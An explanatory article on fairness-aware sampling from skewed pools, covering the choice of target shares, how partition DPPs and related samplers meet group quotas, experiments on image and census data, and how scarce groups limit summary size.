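# Fair subset selection from skewed data: what a fairness-aware sampler can and cannot correct

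## Skewed source data and the choice of a target

Subset selection means picking a few items to represent a large collection. Search engines do it to fill a page with images, machine-learning teams do it to choose training examples, and organisers of citizens' assemblies do it to choose a panel from a list of volunteers. A fairness-aware sampler is an algorithm that selects items so that each group, such as women or men, makes up a chosen share of the subset. Designers of these samplers usually take the collection as given, but many collections are already skewed. A sampler can then meet its chosen shares exactly and still misrepresent the people concerned.

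The best-known example comes from image search. For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson downloaded the top 100 Google image results for each of 96 occupations in July 2013 and asked crowd workers to label the people in them as women or men. For the 45 occupations with usable labels, they compared the results with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the gender of people in each job. Women made up 11% of the people pictured for "CEO" and 27% of US chief executives, according to the University of Washington's press release on the study, *Who's a CEO?* (2015). *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (Celis and Keswani, 2019) cites these figures slightly differently, as 10% and 28%.

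Chief executives were an extreme case. In nearly half of the occupations, women's share of the images was within five percentage points of their share of the workforce. Images of telemarketers overrepresented women, who made up 64% of the images and 50% of the workforce. On average, a job held equally by women and men would have had about 45% women in its images. Pew Research Center (2018) later found a similar modest gap across 105 jobs, where women were 40% of the people pictured and 46% of those employed.

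The pool is the dataset, or set of people, from which the sampler selects. The population of interest is the people or things that the selection should reflect, in this case US chief executives. The summary is the subset that the sampler selects, which has a fixed size *k*. A group is a set of items that share an attribute, such as the apparent gender of the person in the picture. The target proportions are the shares of the summary that the groups should have.

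Google's top 100 results are already a selection from a much larger pool, and Kay and colleagues did not try to establish whether the skew came from the web pages or from Google's ranking. The distinction makes no difference for a sampler that starts from those results, because they are its pool. The calculations below assume, as a round figure, that women make up 10% of the pool.

### Four faults of a pool

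The simplest fault is proportion skew, in which the groups have the wrong shares of the pool but each group's members are a representative sample of that group. If the CEO images show too few women, but those women are representative of women who run companies, a sampler can correct the imbalance by picking women at a higher rate than men, if there are enough of them.

Changing the sampling rate cannot help when the source data contains no one from a group. In December 2019, Celis and Keswani again collected the top 100 images for the same 96 occupations. Women's share of the images had risen to 45%, from 37% in the earlier collection. But for 35 of the occupations, no image was labelled as showing a dark-skinned person of the gender less common in that job. An overall count of women and men would not show this gap. Part of the gap may be due to the labelling, since only 57% of the images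 had both a gender and a skin-tone label.

Within-group skew, where the members of a group in the pool differ systematically from the group as a whole, is harder to see. Kay and colleagues found that many pictures of female construction workers were sexualised caricatures, so raising the share of women would have meant showing more caricatures.

The fourth fault is in the labels and scores that the dataset records for its items. A sampler uses labels to identify an item's group, and often uses scores to decide which items to prefer. Three crowd workers reached a majority on gender for only 64% of the "firefighter" images, largely because the pictures showed dark silhouettes in uniform, which some of the workers marked as male. Cai (2026), in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, gives an invented example of a problem with scores. A college admissions officer weights school grades and SAT results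 equally and takes the 500 highest scorers. The list has 150 women and 30 Black students, but the college's rules require at least 200 and 50. Cai attributes the shortfall to gender and race disparities in SAT scores. The gap alone does not show whether the scores understate what those applicants can do.

The four can occur together, but the published CEO figures concern only the first. They show that women were underrepresented in the images, but not which women appeared.

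### Three targets for forty images

Suppose the summary will have 40 images, and women make up 10% of the pool and hold 27% of the jobs. Three targets are common.

| Target | Share of women | Women among 40 images |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the pool | 10% | 4 |
| Shares of the population of interest | 27% | 11 (10.8 before rounding) |
| Equal shares | 50% | 20 |

*Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization* (Celis, Keswani and colleagues, 2018), which presents an early fairness-aware sampler for image sets, gives formulas for the first and third targets. If group *i* has *m*<sub>i</sub> of the *m* items in the pool, proportional representation gives it *k* · *m*<sub>i</sub>/*m* of the *k* places. With *p* groups, equal representation gives each one *k*/*p* places. The second target replaces *m*<sub>i</sub>/*m* with a share from outside the pool. The sampler accepts any set of numbers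 that adds up to *k*, so a user could also enter the second target, but the paper does not include it among its examples.

They leave the choice between the two to the user, and describe proportional representation as useful for avoiding distortion of the ground truth. It does this only when the pool matches the ground truth. In their opening example, a search for "CEO", women make up 11% of the results but 27% of actual CEOs. Applying the proportional formula to a pool with 11% women would produce a subset that is also 11% women.

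This definition was still in use in 2026, when Cai described the goal of fair top-*k* selection (choosing the *k* highest-scoring candidates under fairness limits) as giving each protected group roughly the share it has "in the whole dataset". In the formal version of the problem, the user sets the limits, so they need not match the dataset's shares. But a user who follows the stated goal will reproduce any skew in the dataset.

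The pool-based target does little in such a case. A simple random draw of 40 images from a large pool with 10% women yields four women on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. Requiring exactly four removes that variation and usefully prevents a sampler that favours men from selecting even fewer women. But it leaves the 17-point gap between the pool and the job unchanged, at about seven images in 40, or 68 in 400.

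### Where a target can come from

Could a careful analyst work out the right share from the pool itself? Let π be women's share of the job, and suppose that pictures of women enter the pool at *r* times the rate of pictures of men. Women's share of the pool is then

π*r* / (π*r* + 1 − π).

A pool will be 10% women if women hold 10% of the jobs and their pictures are collected at the same rate as men's (π = 0.10, *r* = 1). The same 10% results if women hold 27% of the jobs and their pictures are collected at 0.3 times the men's rate, or if they hold half the jobs and *r* is about 0.11. Counting the images more carefully or collecting more of them the same way cannot distinguish these cases. The value of π or *r* has to come from another source, typically a census or a labour survey.

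Outside figures can also be out of date or describe the wrong population. The 27% comes from 2012 and covers the United States. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent official figure of 33.0%, which would raise the target for 40 images from 11 women to 13. A search engine with users in many countries would have to decide whether American executives are the right population.

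Even a perfect census would not determine what shares a summary ought to show. Zheng and colleagues study this problem in generated text. They asked each of six language models 30 times to create a CEO in the United States, and between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women. Whether that is a success or a failure depends on whether it is compared with women's share of current chief executives (33.0%), their share of US residents (49.8%), an equal share for each category (50.0%), or no target at all. In their account, an evaluator who wants a target must decide what is being shared out and for what use, whose representation counts and why, how to divide the shares among those people, and which source will supply the numbers. An accurate workforce survey can supply the numbers, but it does not settle the other three decisions.

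They choose the resident population as the target for their own purpose. They would accept workforce shares if someone first declared and defended the aim of reproducing the workforce. That aim is easier to defend in image search than in fiction, since many users assume the people in the results actually hold the job, whereas an invented character represents no particular person.

The choice of target has a large effect on measurement. Zheng and colleagues scored the models' characters on race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, using a divergence that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Changing only the target from population shares to equal shares moved the score for a single combination of place, role and attribute by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, depending on the model. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), on image generators, proposes that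 developers declare their target in advance and then report how closely the output matches it. Outsiders could then see and dispute the target, which may still be a bad one.

### The dispute over the targets

Pool shares are clearly a good target in one case, when the pool is itself the population of interest. A curator choosing forty photographs to show what a company's archive contains should keep the archive's proportions, because adding women would hide the archive's bias from the viewer. Pool shares also need no outside data. Image search adds a commercial argument, since Kay and colleagues found that people rated results for male-dominated jobs more highly when more of the images showed men. But the same preference would justify exaggerating the stereotype, so it is a poor guide to fairness.

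The argument for population shares is that they are accurate. Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the percentage of women in various jobs, and the estimates correlated well with the official figures (an R² of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Results with realistic shares would therefore look normal to most users, and for most jobs, reaching those shares would take only small changes.

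One objection to this is that accurate shares can carry past exclusion forward. Zheng and colleagues point out that the make-up of an occupation results from schooling, barriers to entry and promotion, personnel practices and discrimination. Copying that make-up in a summary treats the effects of all these as facts about who belongs in the job. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, recount a more serious case from American life insurance in the 1880s. Insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit. They justified this with census data showing higher death rates among Black Americans, which slavery and discrimination had helped to produce.

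Equal shares do not depend on proportions shaped by past exclusion, which is why Celis and colleagues mention them as a remedy for historical bias. But when 20 women and 20 men represent a workforce that is 27% female, each woman in the workforce gets 2.7 times the weight of each man. The result also depends on how the categories are drawn. Splitting one group into two raises its members' combined share, as Zheng and colleagues note, even though the population is unchanged.

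The most common worry about equal shares is that they misstate the world. An experiment by Kay and colleagues gives some evidence of how much they might mislead. Participants estimated gender shares, saw search results with altered shares two weeks later, and then gave new estimates. The altered results accounted for about 7% of the new estimate. At that rate, a page with 50% women instead of 27% would raise a viewer's estimate by about 1.6 percentage points, and correcting a page from 10% to 27% would raise it by about 1.2. A single viewing would therefore do little harm or good. Cultivation theory, which comes from research on television, predicts that the effects of small exposures add up over the years, but the experiment measured only the immediate effect. If the effects do add up, both the false impression that critics fear and the weakening of stereotypes that supporters hope for would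 grow.

The best target therefore depends largely on how viewers use the summary. If they read it as a description of the workforce, population shares are the easiest to defend. Someone looking for one good picture for a presentation is not reading the page as a statistic, and equal shares would give them 20 women to choose from instead of four.

### "Representative" data and the EU duty

Asking for a "representative" summary does not settle the choice of target, because the word has several meanings, which Chasalow and Levy trace through the history of statistics and politics. A representative item can be a typical one, and forty typical chief executives might all be men. A representative sample can be one with the same proportions as the population, which means 11 women. The word can also mean coverage, which one woman might be enough to provide. Since a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy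 Neyman, it has also applied to sampling methods. If every member's chance of selection is known, a sample with lopsided shares can still support accurate estimates, because weights correct the imbalance.

Matching a population's proportions also requires someone to choose which attributes count, because no forty people can match a population on gender, age, region, industry and every combination of these. Chasalow and Levy give *Middletown*, Helen and Robert Lynd's 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, as a cautionary example. The public took it as a portrait of ordinary America, but the Lynds had looked for a town with few Black and foreign-born residents, and they left Black residents out of their results.

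The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including hiring systems. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text in force since 27 July 2026. It requires the data used to train, validate and test these systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups in relation to whom the system is meant to be used, and developers must identify gaps in the data and ways to address them. This wording points to a population outside the dataset, so matching the dataset's own shares is unlikely to be enough to comply. Article 10 sets no numbers and does not list the attributes on which the data must be representative.

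The duty does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the starting dates, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. It left the sentence on representativeness unchanged. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

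## How a sampler meets group quotas, and tests on skewed pools

A user first sets quotas, the numbers of selected items that must come from each group, such as 20 women and 20 men. A pool with 400 pictures of women and 44 of men offers about 5 × 10<sup>45</sup> ways to meet these quotas. Celis and colleagues choose among them by diversity, favoring pictures that look unlike one another so that a page of results doesn't fill with near-duplicates. Meeting the quotas may require a less varied set than the sampler would otherwise select. The loss of variety depends on how the sampler measures diversity and on what the pool contains.

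### Diversity as volume

To compare pictures, a program first turns each into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes its content. Suppose two numbers are enough, one for office content and one for outdoor content. Picture A shows an office and has the vector (1, 0). Picture B shows a building site and has (0, 1). Picture C shows an office with a large window and has (0.8, 0.6). All three vectors have length 1.

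The geometric diversity of a set is the squared volume of the box that its vectors span. With two vectors, the box is a parallelogram and the volume is its area. A and B are at right angles, so they span a full square of area 1. A and C point in similar directions and span a much flatter shape. The calculation uses the dot products of the vectors, which measure how far they overlap. A and C have a dot product of 0.8, and each has a dot product of 1 with itself, so their diversity is the determinant

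1 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.

The general formula is *G*(*S*) = det(*V*<sub>S</sub>*V*<sub>S</sub><sup>T</sup>), where the rows of *V*<sub>S</sub> are the vectors of the selected items. Two identical pictures have zero diversity, as does any set with more pictures than features. For example, A, B and C lie in a plane, so they enclose no volume. There must therefore be at least as many features as pictures in the summary.

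A *k*-DPP (a determinantal point process of size *k*) draws a set of *k* items with probability proportional to its geometric diversity. Odile Macchi studied determinantal processes in 1975 as a model of fermions, quantum particles that avoid one another. In the original version the size of the set varies from draw to draw. Kulesza and Taskar, in *k-DPPs*, fixed the size in 2011, because a search engine may want to show exactly ten results. For *k* = 2, the three pictures give these chances:

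| Pair | Dot product | Geometric diversity | Chance under the *k*-DPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| A and C | 0.8 | 0.36 | 18% |
| B and C | 0.6 | 0.64 | 32% |

The *k*-DPP usually returns a diverse set, but not always the most diverse one. Finding the most diverse set of a given size is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large pool, whereas sampling from a *k*-DPP is fast.

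Suppose A and B show men and C shows a woman. A uniform draw of two pictures returns two men a third of the time. The *k*-DPP returns two men half of the time, because the men's pictures happen to have the most different backgrounds. Neither of the two features records gender, so the sampler does not select for a mix of women and men.

Real features can make a *k*-DPP's selections either more or less balanced, so a user who needs a particular share of a group cannot rely on the *k*-DPP to produce it. Celis, Deshpande and colleagues (2016), in *How to be Fair and Diverse?*, drew from 200 pictures of male scientists and 200 of female scientists, and the *k*-DPP's selections were significantly less balanced by gender than uniform random ones. In the 2018 paper, however, the *k*-DPP's selections from census records with 31.7% women had an average imbalance score corresponding to about 39% women,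 which is closer to equality than the pool.

### Adding the quotas

The P-DPP (partition DPP) is a *k*-DPP that allows only the sets that meet the quota for every group. The partition in its name is the division of the pool into groups, with each item in exactly one. If 𝓑 is the collection of sets that meet the quotas, the P-DPP draws a set *S* from 𝓑 with probability

*G*(*S*) / (the sum of *G*(*T*) over all *T* in 𝓑),

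and never draws any other set. With a quota of one man and one woman, the pair A and B drops out of the example. A and C now come up 36% of the time, and B and C 64%. Both figures have doubled, and the ratio between them is the same as before.

Many other rules would also meet the quotas. Celis and colleagues chose this one because, of all of them, it changes the *k*-DPP's probabilities least. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions *r* and *q* is

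*D*(*r*‖*q*) = Σ *r*(*S*) log(*r*(*S*)/*q*(*S*)).

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The proof takes one step. Let *q* be the *k*-DPP, *c* its chance of meeting the quotas by luck, and *q*\* the P-DPP. For every set that meets the quotas, *q*(*S*) = *c* · *q*\*(*S*). Any rule *r* that always meets the quotas therefore satisfies

*D*(*r*‖*q*) = *D*(*r*‖*q*\*) + log(1/*c*).

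The last term does not depend on *r*, and the term before it is smallest, at zero, when *r* is the P-DPP.

Celis and colleagues call the remainder, log(1/*c*), the price of fairness. In the three-picture example *c* is one half, so the price of fairness is log 2, or about 0.69. It measures how unlikely an unconstrained sample is to meet the quotas, rather than a loss of diversity as the name suggests. For example, suppose a pool has 400 women and 44 men, and every picture is completely unlike every other, so that all vectors have length 1 and meet at right angles. Every set of 40 then has the same diversity, so requiring exactly 20 men doesn't reduce it. But the chance of drawing exactly 20 men without that requirement is about three in a trillion, which makes the price of fairness about 26.

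Celis and colleagues prove that the price of fairness is close to zero under certain conditions. The main condition is that each group's features have about as many strong independent directions as the group has places in its quota. When the conditions hold, an ordinary *k*-DPP meets the quotas almost every time. The result therefore mostly applies to pools that hardly need correcting, and a pool with too few men will not usually satisfy the main condition for a quota of 20.

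They also tested the condition on synthetic data. From 200 random vectors, a third of them in one group, they drew 100 with a target of 50 from each group. The *k*-DPP drew about a third of its sample from the smaller group, matching that group's share of the pool. They then shrank the weaker directions within each group until the condition held, and the *k*-DPP drew almost equally from both groups. This suggested a shortcut, which is to alter the vectors this way and then run any *k*-DPP sampler. On the synthetic data, the sets chosen by this shortcut were as diverse as the P-DPP's when scored on the original vectors (a log diversity of 457.5 against 457.2).

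### Why exact sampling is hard

To draw from either distribution exactly, a program needs the sum in the denominator, and a pool of 444 pictures has about 10<sup>57</sup> subsets of size 40. For the *k*-DPP, the sum can be computed without enumerating the subsets. *Learning the Parameters of Determinantal Point Process Kernels* (2014) gives it as a polynomial in the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products. The polynomial is the sum of the products of each choice of *k* eigenvalues. The matrix for A, B and C has eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0. The products of the pairs of eigenvalues add up to 2, the total of the diversity column in the table above.

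A short recursion computes this polynomial in about *Nk* steps for *N* items, according to *Data Curation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials by Determinantal Point Processes* (2026), which uses *k*-DPPs to choose training data for models of atoms. The exact sampler then runs two loops. The first draws *k* eigenvectors at random, with probabilities that depend on their eigenvalues. The second draws the items one at a time and adjusts the remaining directions after each draw.

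This method doesn't work with quotas, because the eigenvalues describe the whole pool and don't show which group each item came from. One alternative is to keep drawing from the *k*-DPP until a set meets the quotas. That takes 1/*c* draws on average, which is two in the three-picture example but more than 300 billion in the pool of 444 completely dissimilar pictures.

Celis, Deshpande and colleagues (2016), in *On the Complexity of Constrained Determinantal Point Processes*, found an exact method that works for a small number of groups. It attaches a variable to each group, say *M* for men and *W* for women, and builds a polynomial whose coefficients are the sums the sampler needs. For the three pictures the polynomial is

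1 + 2*M* + *W* + *M*<sup>2</sup> + *MW*.

The coefficient of *MW* is 1, the combined diversity of the two mixed pairs (0.36 + 0.64). A large pool has too many terms for a program to list one by one, but the program can compute the polynomial's value at any chosen *M* and *W* from a single determinant. With enough of these values, it can recover all the coefficients by interpolation.

The number of coefficients limits the method. Two groups of 400 and 44 have at most 401 × 45, or about 18,000, coefficients. Splitting the same pool into eight equal groups would allow about 10<sup>14</sup>. When the number of groups has no limit, the problem is #P-hard, which means that a fast exact method could also be used to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Even a good approximation may be infeasible in that case, because it would also approximate the mixed discriminant,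 a matrix quantity for which nobody had an efficient approximation scheme when the paper came out.

Approximate methods start from a set that meets the quotas and repeatedly make small random changes to it. The 2016 image experiments used a Markov chain for this. Each step proposes swapping a selected picture for an unselected one. The swap is rejected if it breaks a quota, and otherwise accepted with a probability that depends on how it would change the set's diversity. After enough steps, the probability that the chain is at a given set should be close to the probability of that set under the P-DPP.

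A chain that swaps one item at a time can get stuck, however. Suppose man 1 and woman 2 posed in front of the same bookshelf, man 2 and woman 1 posed in front of the same window, and the features record only the background. With a quota of one man and one woman, a pair with matching backgrounds has zero diversity, so the only possible pairs are man 1 with woman 1 and man 2 with woman 2. No single swap leads from one pair to the other, but replacing both pictures at once does. Alimohammadi, Anari and colleagues proved in *Fractionally Log-Concave and Sector-Stable Polynomials* (2021) that, for any fixed number of groups, a chain that replaces several items at a time gets close to the P-DPP in a reasonable number of steps.

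### Sample-and-Project

In 2018, Celis and colleagues proposed a faster approximation, which builds the summary one item at a time:

1. Pick any group that has not yet filled its quota.
2. Draw one item from that group, with probability proportional to the squared length of its vector.
3. Add the item to the summary. From every vector in the pool, subtract the part that points in the same direction as the new item's vector.
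4. Repeat until every quota is full.

The subtraction, or projection, produces diversity. If a picture closely resembles one already in the summary, its vector loses most of its length, so the picture loses most of its chance of being drawn later. A vector at right angles to those already selected keeps its full length. The method uses a standard fact about determinants, that the diversity of a set equals the product of the squared lengths its vectors have left when they enter the summary.

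In the three-picture example, if the algorithm starts with the women, it has to take C, the only woman. The projection then shortens A to (0.36, −0.48), with a squared length of 0.36, and B to (−0.48, 0.64), with a squared length of 0.64. Drawing a man with those weights gives exactly the P-DPP's chances, 36% and 64%. If the algorithm starts with the men, A and B still have the same length, so it picks each half of the time and then takes C. The result can therefore depend on the order of the groups, which the user chooses.

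The quotas always hold exactly, and the algorithm's errors affect only how often each permitted set comes up. Celis and colleagues prove a limit on those errors for pools that satisfy β-balance, which roughly requires each group's features to vary as widely as the whole pool's. For these pools, no set comes up more than *k*<sub>1</sub>! · *k*<sub>2</sub>! ⋯ *k*<sub>p</sub>! · β<sup>2*k*</sup> times as often as it would under the P-DPP, where *k*<sub>1</sub> to *k*<sub>p</sub> are the quotas and β is at least 1. For two quotas of 20, the factorials alone come to about 6 × 10<sup>36</sup>. The actual errors may be far smaller, but a limit that large offers no practical assurance, so the case for the algorithm rests on its speed and on experiments.

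The sampler is fast. The work grows in proportion to the number of items times the number of features times the size of the summary, so choosing 40 pictures from 444, with 128 features each, takes about 2.3 million basic steps.

### Sampling each group separately

A simpler way to meet quotas is to run an ordinary *k*-DPP within each group and combine the results. This method is easy to program and stays fast however many groups there are. However, it samples each group independently, so it doesn't prevent similarities between groups. The 20 women will look different from one another, and so will the 20 men, but a woman and a man may be standing in front of the same bookshelf.

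In the three-picture example, separate sampling picks A or B with equal probability and adds C, even though A and C are nearly alike. On the balanced pool of scientists, Celis and colleagues drew between 20 and 100 pictures, and separate sampling gave significantly less diverse sets than the P-DPP, whose sets were about as diverse as those of the unconstrained *k*-DPP. Separate sampling loses diversity only when the features of different groups overlap, as they nearly always do in pictures of people in similar jobs.

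### Later methods with quotas

Later work mostly measures diversity by distance instead of volume, and searches for one good set instead of drawing sets at random. *Fair Diversity Maximization via Local Search* (Ansari, Azizeddin and colleagues, 2026) aims to maximize the smallest distance between any two selected items while meeting exact quotas. Its method starts from a set that meets the quotas and repairs pairs that are too close, without changing the group counts. It reaches at least a quarter of the best possible distance for any fixed number of groups, and at least half for two groups, which is the best any fast method can guarantee unless P = NP.

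All of these samplers put each item in a single group, but a photograph can show both a woman and a man, and a person belongs to several groups. Mahabadi, Narayanan and Sivashankar (2026), in *Local Search for Fair Max-Min Diversification*, allow groups to overlap and give each one a lower and an upper limit, but the running time rises extremely fast with the number of groups. Xu, Zhang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fair Subset Selection Across Overlapping Categories*, replace fixed counts with a reward for improving whichever category the selection currently covers worst. This suits a user who wants every category covered and has no particular shares in mind, but it does not guarantee a set count, such as 20 women.

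### Image pools with too few men

In 2016, Celis and colleagues tested quotas on deliberately skewed pools of images. They collected the top 200 Google images for each of four searches: "Scientist Male", "Scientist Female", "Painter Male" and "Painter Female". They kept all 400 pictures of women and randomly deleted pictures of men until men made up between 10% and 50% of the pool, with a new random deletion for each repetition. From each pool they drew 40 pictures, with quotas of 20 women and 20 men for the P-DPP and for separate sampling. The 2018 paper repeats the test and links to the same images.

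At the worst skew, the P-DPP returned 20 men every time, as its quotas required, compared with about four in a uniform draw. The experiments could also show results that weren't fixed in advance, namely how the summaries divided between scientists and painters, for which there was no quota, and how much the quotas reduced diversity.

The P-DPP did well on the division by profession. Both papers scored the summaries on balance across all four categories, and in both the P-DPP significantly beat the *k*-DPP and uniform sampling. As the pool became more skewed, summaries from those two methods became much less balanced, while the P-DPP's balance stayed roughly level. In the 2016 paper, the P-DPP also beat separate sampling. Its success is partly due to the test's design, because random deletion removes about as many male scientists as male painters, which left the remaining men about evenly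 divided between the professions. A pool that had lost mainly its male painters would have been a harder test.

The papers disagree about the cost in diversity. In 2016 the *k*-DPP's selections were significantly more diverse than the P-DPP's. In 2018 the *k*-DPP's average was still higher, but the gap was not significant. The two tests differed in several ways:

| | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Image patches used to build the features | 36,000 | about 10,000 |
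| Features per picture | 256 | 128 |
| Sampling method | Markov chain with single swaps | Sample-and-Project |
| Repetitions | 100 | 200 |
| *k*-DPP's advantage in diversity | significant | not significant |

In both years the features came from SIFT descriptors, which summarise patterns of light and dark in small patches of an image. A clustering algorithm sorted the patches into 256 or 128 types, and each image's vector recorded how common each type was in it.

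The number of repetitions does not explain the disagreement, because the gap disappeared in the test with more repetitions, where the same gap would have been easier to detect. The sampling method might explain it. In 2018 the *k*-DPP results also came from Sample-and-Project, which is only approximate even without quotas. In the three-picture example it returns the most diverse pair 45% of the time, compared with 50% for the true *k*-DPP. If it also understated the *k*-DPP's diversity on real images, the gap would have looked smaller than it was. The shorter list of features may also have mattered. Neither paper tested these factors separately, so the cause is uncertain.

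The 2016 paper gives a plausible reason to expect some loss of diversity. When men are 10% of the pool, the P-DPP has to fill half of the summary from a small set of pictures, so it has less freedom to choose ones that differ from the rest. The paper predicts that the gap would close as the number of men rose, even if their share stayed the same. If so, a pool of 4,000 women and 440 men would lose much less diversity than one of 400 women and 44 men. The experiments did not test this, because the number of men and their share always changed together.

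The loss of diversity from quotas also depends on how a user measures diversity, so a small loss under one measure may be a large one under another. *Core-sets for Fair and Diverse Data Summarization* (Mahabadi and Trajanovski, 2023) tested quotas on batches of Reddit messages from different times, with larger quotas for recent batches. The quotas lowered the sum of the distances between all selected messages by about 1%. They lowered the sum of each message's distance to its nearest neighbour by a few per cent to 20%, and the smallest distance between any two messages by about 50%. The smallest distance depends on a single pair, so one forced choice can sharply reduce it while barely changing the sum over all pairs. Geometric diversity is also sensitive to near-duplicates, since two identical items reduce it to zero.

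### Census records

The census test in the 2018 paper changed the group shares by about as much and used far more data. Celis and colleagues took the Adult dataset, which has about 45,000 records. Each record lists 14 features, such as age and education, and whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They removed incomplete records and picked 5,000 of the rest at random as the pool. Turning categories into yes-or-no fields gave each record about 50 numbers. Any set of more than about 50 records would then have had no volume, which would have limited the summary to that size. They therefore added products of pairs of features, which brought the total to 992 numbers per record, and drew 400 records at a time.

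They ran the test once with gender as the group and once with race, which they divided into Caucasian (85.7% of the pool) and non-Caucasian (14.3%). For each, they tried equal shares and the pool's own shares. The average log diversity over 100 draws was as follows:

| Quotas | *k*-DPP (no quotas) | P-DPP | Separate sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, equal shares | 489 | 490 | 410 |
| Gender, pool shares | 489 | 482 | 409 |
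| Race, equal shares | 487 | 476 | 366 |
| Race, pool shares | 487 | 488 | 426 |

The paper's discussion of these results incorrectly states that the P-DPP matches the *k*-DPP for gender at pool shares and race at equal shares. The published figures show that they match for gender at equal shares and race at pool shares.

The largest change was for race, where the quotas raised the non-Caucasian share from 14.3% to 50% and log diversity fell from 487 to 476. A uniform random draw scored −67 on average, so the P-DPP kept about 98% of the *k*-DPP's advantage over chance. Single draws from either method varied by about 12, slightly more than the difference of 11 between the averages. But with 100 draws for each method, that difference is too large to be a fluke, so the quotas did reduce diversity. Separate sampling reduced log diversity by 121 for the same shares, which is good evidence that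 comparing items across groups is worth the extra work.

For gender, equal shares did not reduce diversity, but keeping the pool's own 31.7% women reduced it by 7. A quota that matches the pool can still push the sampler away from its most diverse choices. Without quotas, the *k*-DPP chose about 39% women from these records, which suggests that women's records added more variety than their share of the pool would imply.

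The results for race suggested the same. When Celis and colleagues drew records uniformly at random within each group, with no attempt at diversity, selections with equal shares of the two racial groups scored 16, and selections that kept the pool's shares scored −65. In this dataset at least, taking more records from the smaller group made the selection more varied as well as more balanced.

### Conditions that favoured the sampler

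The image tests created skew by deleting pictures at random, so the pools had proportion skew but no within-group skew. If the only men left in the pool had been young men in laboratory coats, a selection of 20 women and 20 men would still have scored perfectly on gender balance. A high diversity score would not rule out such skew either, because it measures how much the selected pictures differ from one another, not how they compare with men outside the pool. The census test also did not compare its records with any outside population.

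The sampler was also given each item's group label. In the image tests, the gender came from the search term, and the census records included gender and race. The sampler used these labels to meet its quotas, and the researchers used the same labels to score the result, so the score could not reveal labeling errors. For example, a picture of a woman that Google returned for "Scientist Male" would have counted as a man in both steps.

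Finally, each group had more than enough items to fill its quota. At the worst skew there were about 44 pictures of men for 20 places, and the census pool had about 715 non-Caucasian records for 200 places. If men had made up 4% of the image pool instead of 10%, only about 17 pictures of them would have remained, too few for any selection method to fill the 20 places.

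## When the pool holds too few members of a group

A quota of 20 men needs at least 20 pictures of men, so the supply of each group limits the size of the summary. Suppose the pool has *m*<sub>g</sub> items from group *g*, and the group's target share is *t*<sub>g</sub>. A summary of *k* items needs *t*<sub>g</sub>*k* items from that group. Without repeats this number cannot exceed *m*<sub>g</sub>, so *k* can be at most *m*<sub>g</sub>/*t*<sub>g</sub>. The same holds for every group, and the largest possible summary therefore has

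*k*<sub>max</sub> = min<sub>g</sub> (*m*<sub>g</sub> / *t*<sub>g</sub>)

items, rounded down if necessary to a size that makes every quota a whole number.

If two groups must have equal shares and the minority group has only 20 items, the summary can contain at most 20/0.5 = 40 items, however many the other group has. A summary of 40 must include all 20 minority items, even any odd or mislabelled ones, so the sampler can only choose among the majority items. Citizens' assemblies run into the same limit. Climate Assembly UK, for example, had only four volunteers from one group whose proportional share was about 6.5 seats.

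The limit can also be written as a fraction of the pool. If women are 10% of the CEO pictures, a summary with 27% women can use at most 37% of the pool (0.10/0.27), and one with equal shares at most 20%. This matters a great deal to a team that wants to keep most of its dataset, but hardly at all to a search engine picking 40 pictures from thousands.

When a summary must include equal shares of every category, a single rare category can limit its total size. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for testing computer vision systems for bias, has outlines of 6,608 people whom annotators perceived as stereotypically male, 4,127 perceived as stereotypically female and 50 perceived as non-binary. A summary with equal shares of the three categories could include at most 150 of these nearly 10,800 people.

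### Crossing gender, skin tone and age

Groups shrink quickly when a user wants a quota for every combination of attributes. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports that in a set of web images, 1,617 showed women and 1,950 showed men, while 318 showed people with darker skin and 3,166 showed people with lighter skin. Only 128 of the 3,336 images with an age label showed seniors. The table below applies these shares to a pool of about 3,500 images, assuming that gender, skin tone and age are unrelated.

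| Age | Women, lighter skin | Men, lighter skin | Women, darker skin | Men, darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies and children | 151 | 182 | 15 | 18 |
| Young people | 583 | 703 | 59 | 71 |
| Adults | 652 | 787 | 66 | 79 |
| Seniors | 55 | 67 | 6 | 7 |

With equal shares of women and men, a summary could contain at most 3,174 pictures. With equal shares of the four combinations of gender and skin tone, the limit falls to 584, because the pool has only 146 darker-skinned women. With equal shares of all 16 combinations, it falls to 96, because the pool has only six senior women with darker skin. In a real pool the attributes may well be related, and that last group could easily be empty. If a group with a positive target is empty, the limit is zero. This would happen for the 35 of 96 occupations in which Celis and Keswani found no image of one combination of gender and skin tone.

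Even a dataset built for balance has this problem. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) uses FairFace, a collection of face images with seven race, nine age and two gender categories, which make 126 groups. The smallest age category has 842 images spread over 14 of those groups, so at least one group has 60 or fewer. A summary with equal shares of all 126 groups could therefore have at most 60 images from each, or 7,560 in total.

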